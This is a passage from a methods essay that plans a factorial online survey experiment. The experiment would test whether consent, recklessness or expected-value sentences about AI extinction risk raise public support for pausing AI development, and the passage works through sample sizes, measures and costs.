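Everyone in the experiment would read the same base text, such as "Some companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Some researchers think it could escape human control and kill everyone." The researcher would then include or omit each of three sentences at random.

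| Sentence | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Consent | The companies never asked you, or anyone else outside their own offices, whether you were willing to take this risk. |
| Recklessness | The companies know about this danger, but they are racing to beat one another and cutting corners on safety tests. |
| Expected value | A 5% chance of this means 400 million expected deaths among people alive today, and many more counting future generations. |
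| Neutral filler | The companies train these systems on large amounts of text, pictures and computer code, using thousands of specialised computer chips. |

Each of the three sentences has 20 words. When the researcher omits one, a neutral sentence replaces it, so every reader gets a text of the same length. The full experiment needs three different neutral sentences. Including or replacing each of the three original sentences makes eight versions, in what researchers call a factorial design. *A Web-Based Intervention to Increase Smokers’ Intentions to Participate* used a smaller factorial design, which crossed two pairs of framings to make four sets of videos.

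O'Keefe, a communication researcher, argues that studies should define a type of message by its content rather than by its effect. A consent message would then be any message that contains the consent sentence, whether or not it makes anyone feel imposed upon. If researchers chose only messages that had already made people indignant, their definition would partly determine the result.

The researcher should write perhaps 10 versions of each sentence, some with "you" and some without, and assign those at random too. Otherwise, the consent sentence might do better only because it addresses the reader as "you" and the other two do not. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story. Even where one option was better on average, the likely range for a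 new study included results favoring the other option.

After reading the message, people would say how worried they are and whether they support a pause, and rank AI among other national issues. They should also estimate the chance of extinction, in case seeing the 5% figure lowers their estimate. To measure a costly action, the researcher could pay everyone a small bonus and let them give some of it to a group that campaigns for a pause. Half the participants, chosen at random, would read the reply about China and less careful companies before answering. Everyone would answer the same questions again a month later.

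### How many people it needs

Suppose that half of people support a pause without a given sentence, and that the researcher wants to detect a rise of 3 percentage points. The usual conditions are a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × 2 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the baseline (0.5) and d is the difference (0.03). The figures 1.96 and 0.842 come from the significance level and the power.

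n = 7.85 × 2 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 4,360

So the experiment needs about 8,700 people, half of whom read the sentence. The same 8,700 can test all three sentences, because each person has either read or not read each one.

That is enough to show that the consent sentence works, but not that it works better than the expected-value sentence. Half the participants read both sentences or neither, so their answers can't show which works better. Detecting a 3-point gap between the sentences therefore takes twice as many people as detecting a 3-point effect of one sentence.

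Testing whether two sentences strengthen or weaken each other requires even more participants. Suppose consent adds 4.5 points when the recklessness sentence is present and 1.5 when it is absent, so the interaction is 3 points. Each of these effects is estimated from only half the participants, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again. The experiment therefore needs four times as many people as one designed to detect a 3-point effect of a single sentence. The same is true of testing whether the reply about China weakens a sentence by 3 points.

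| What the experiment should detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| One sentence adds 3 points | 8,700 |
| One sentence adds 3 points more than another | 17,400 |
| A second sentence, or the reply, changes a sentence's effect by 3 points | 34,900 |
| One sentence adds 1 point | 78,500 |

The last row matters because a 3-point effect from one sentence is possible, but a researcher shouldn't count on it. In the archive that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, a complete advertisement changed vote choice by an average of 2.3 points in the 2018 congressional and state races and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The gaps between advertisements were smaller still. Opinions on pausing AI are probably less fixed than party loyalties, since up to a third of people in recent polls gave no view, and the policy texts in the labelling experiment had large effects. The typical difference that O'Keefe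 and Hoeken report is equivalent to 55% support against 45%, but published studies tend to overstate effects because researchers are less likely to write up failures.

The retest also needs more people. If a 3-point effect falls by half, detecting the remaining 1.5 points takes about 34,900 participants, all of whom have to return for the retest.

Asking people about a pause beforehand would greatly reduce these sample sizes, because someone's first answer predicts most of their second. Gallegos and colleagues calculated that they needed only 500 people per label to detect a 3-point difference on their 100-point scale. That difference is an average shift in strength of support, not 3% more supporters, but it would be enough for comparing sentences. People who have just given an answer may stick to it or guess what the study is about. The researcher could avoid most of this by asking the first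 question a week earlier, among questions on other subjects.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Tappin and Hewitt put the cost of a three-minute online response at about $0.75, so surveying 17,400 people would cost roughly $13,000. A nationally representative sample and a retest would cost more.
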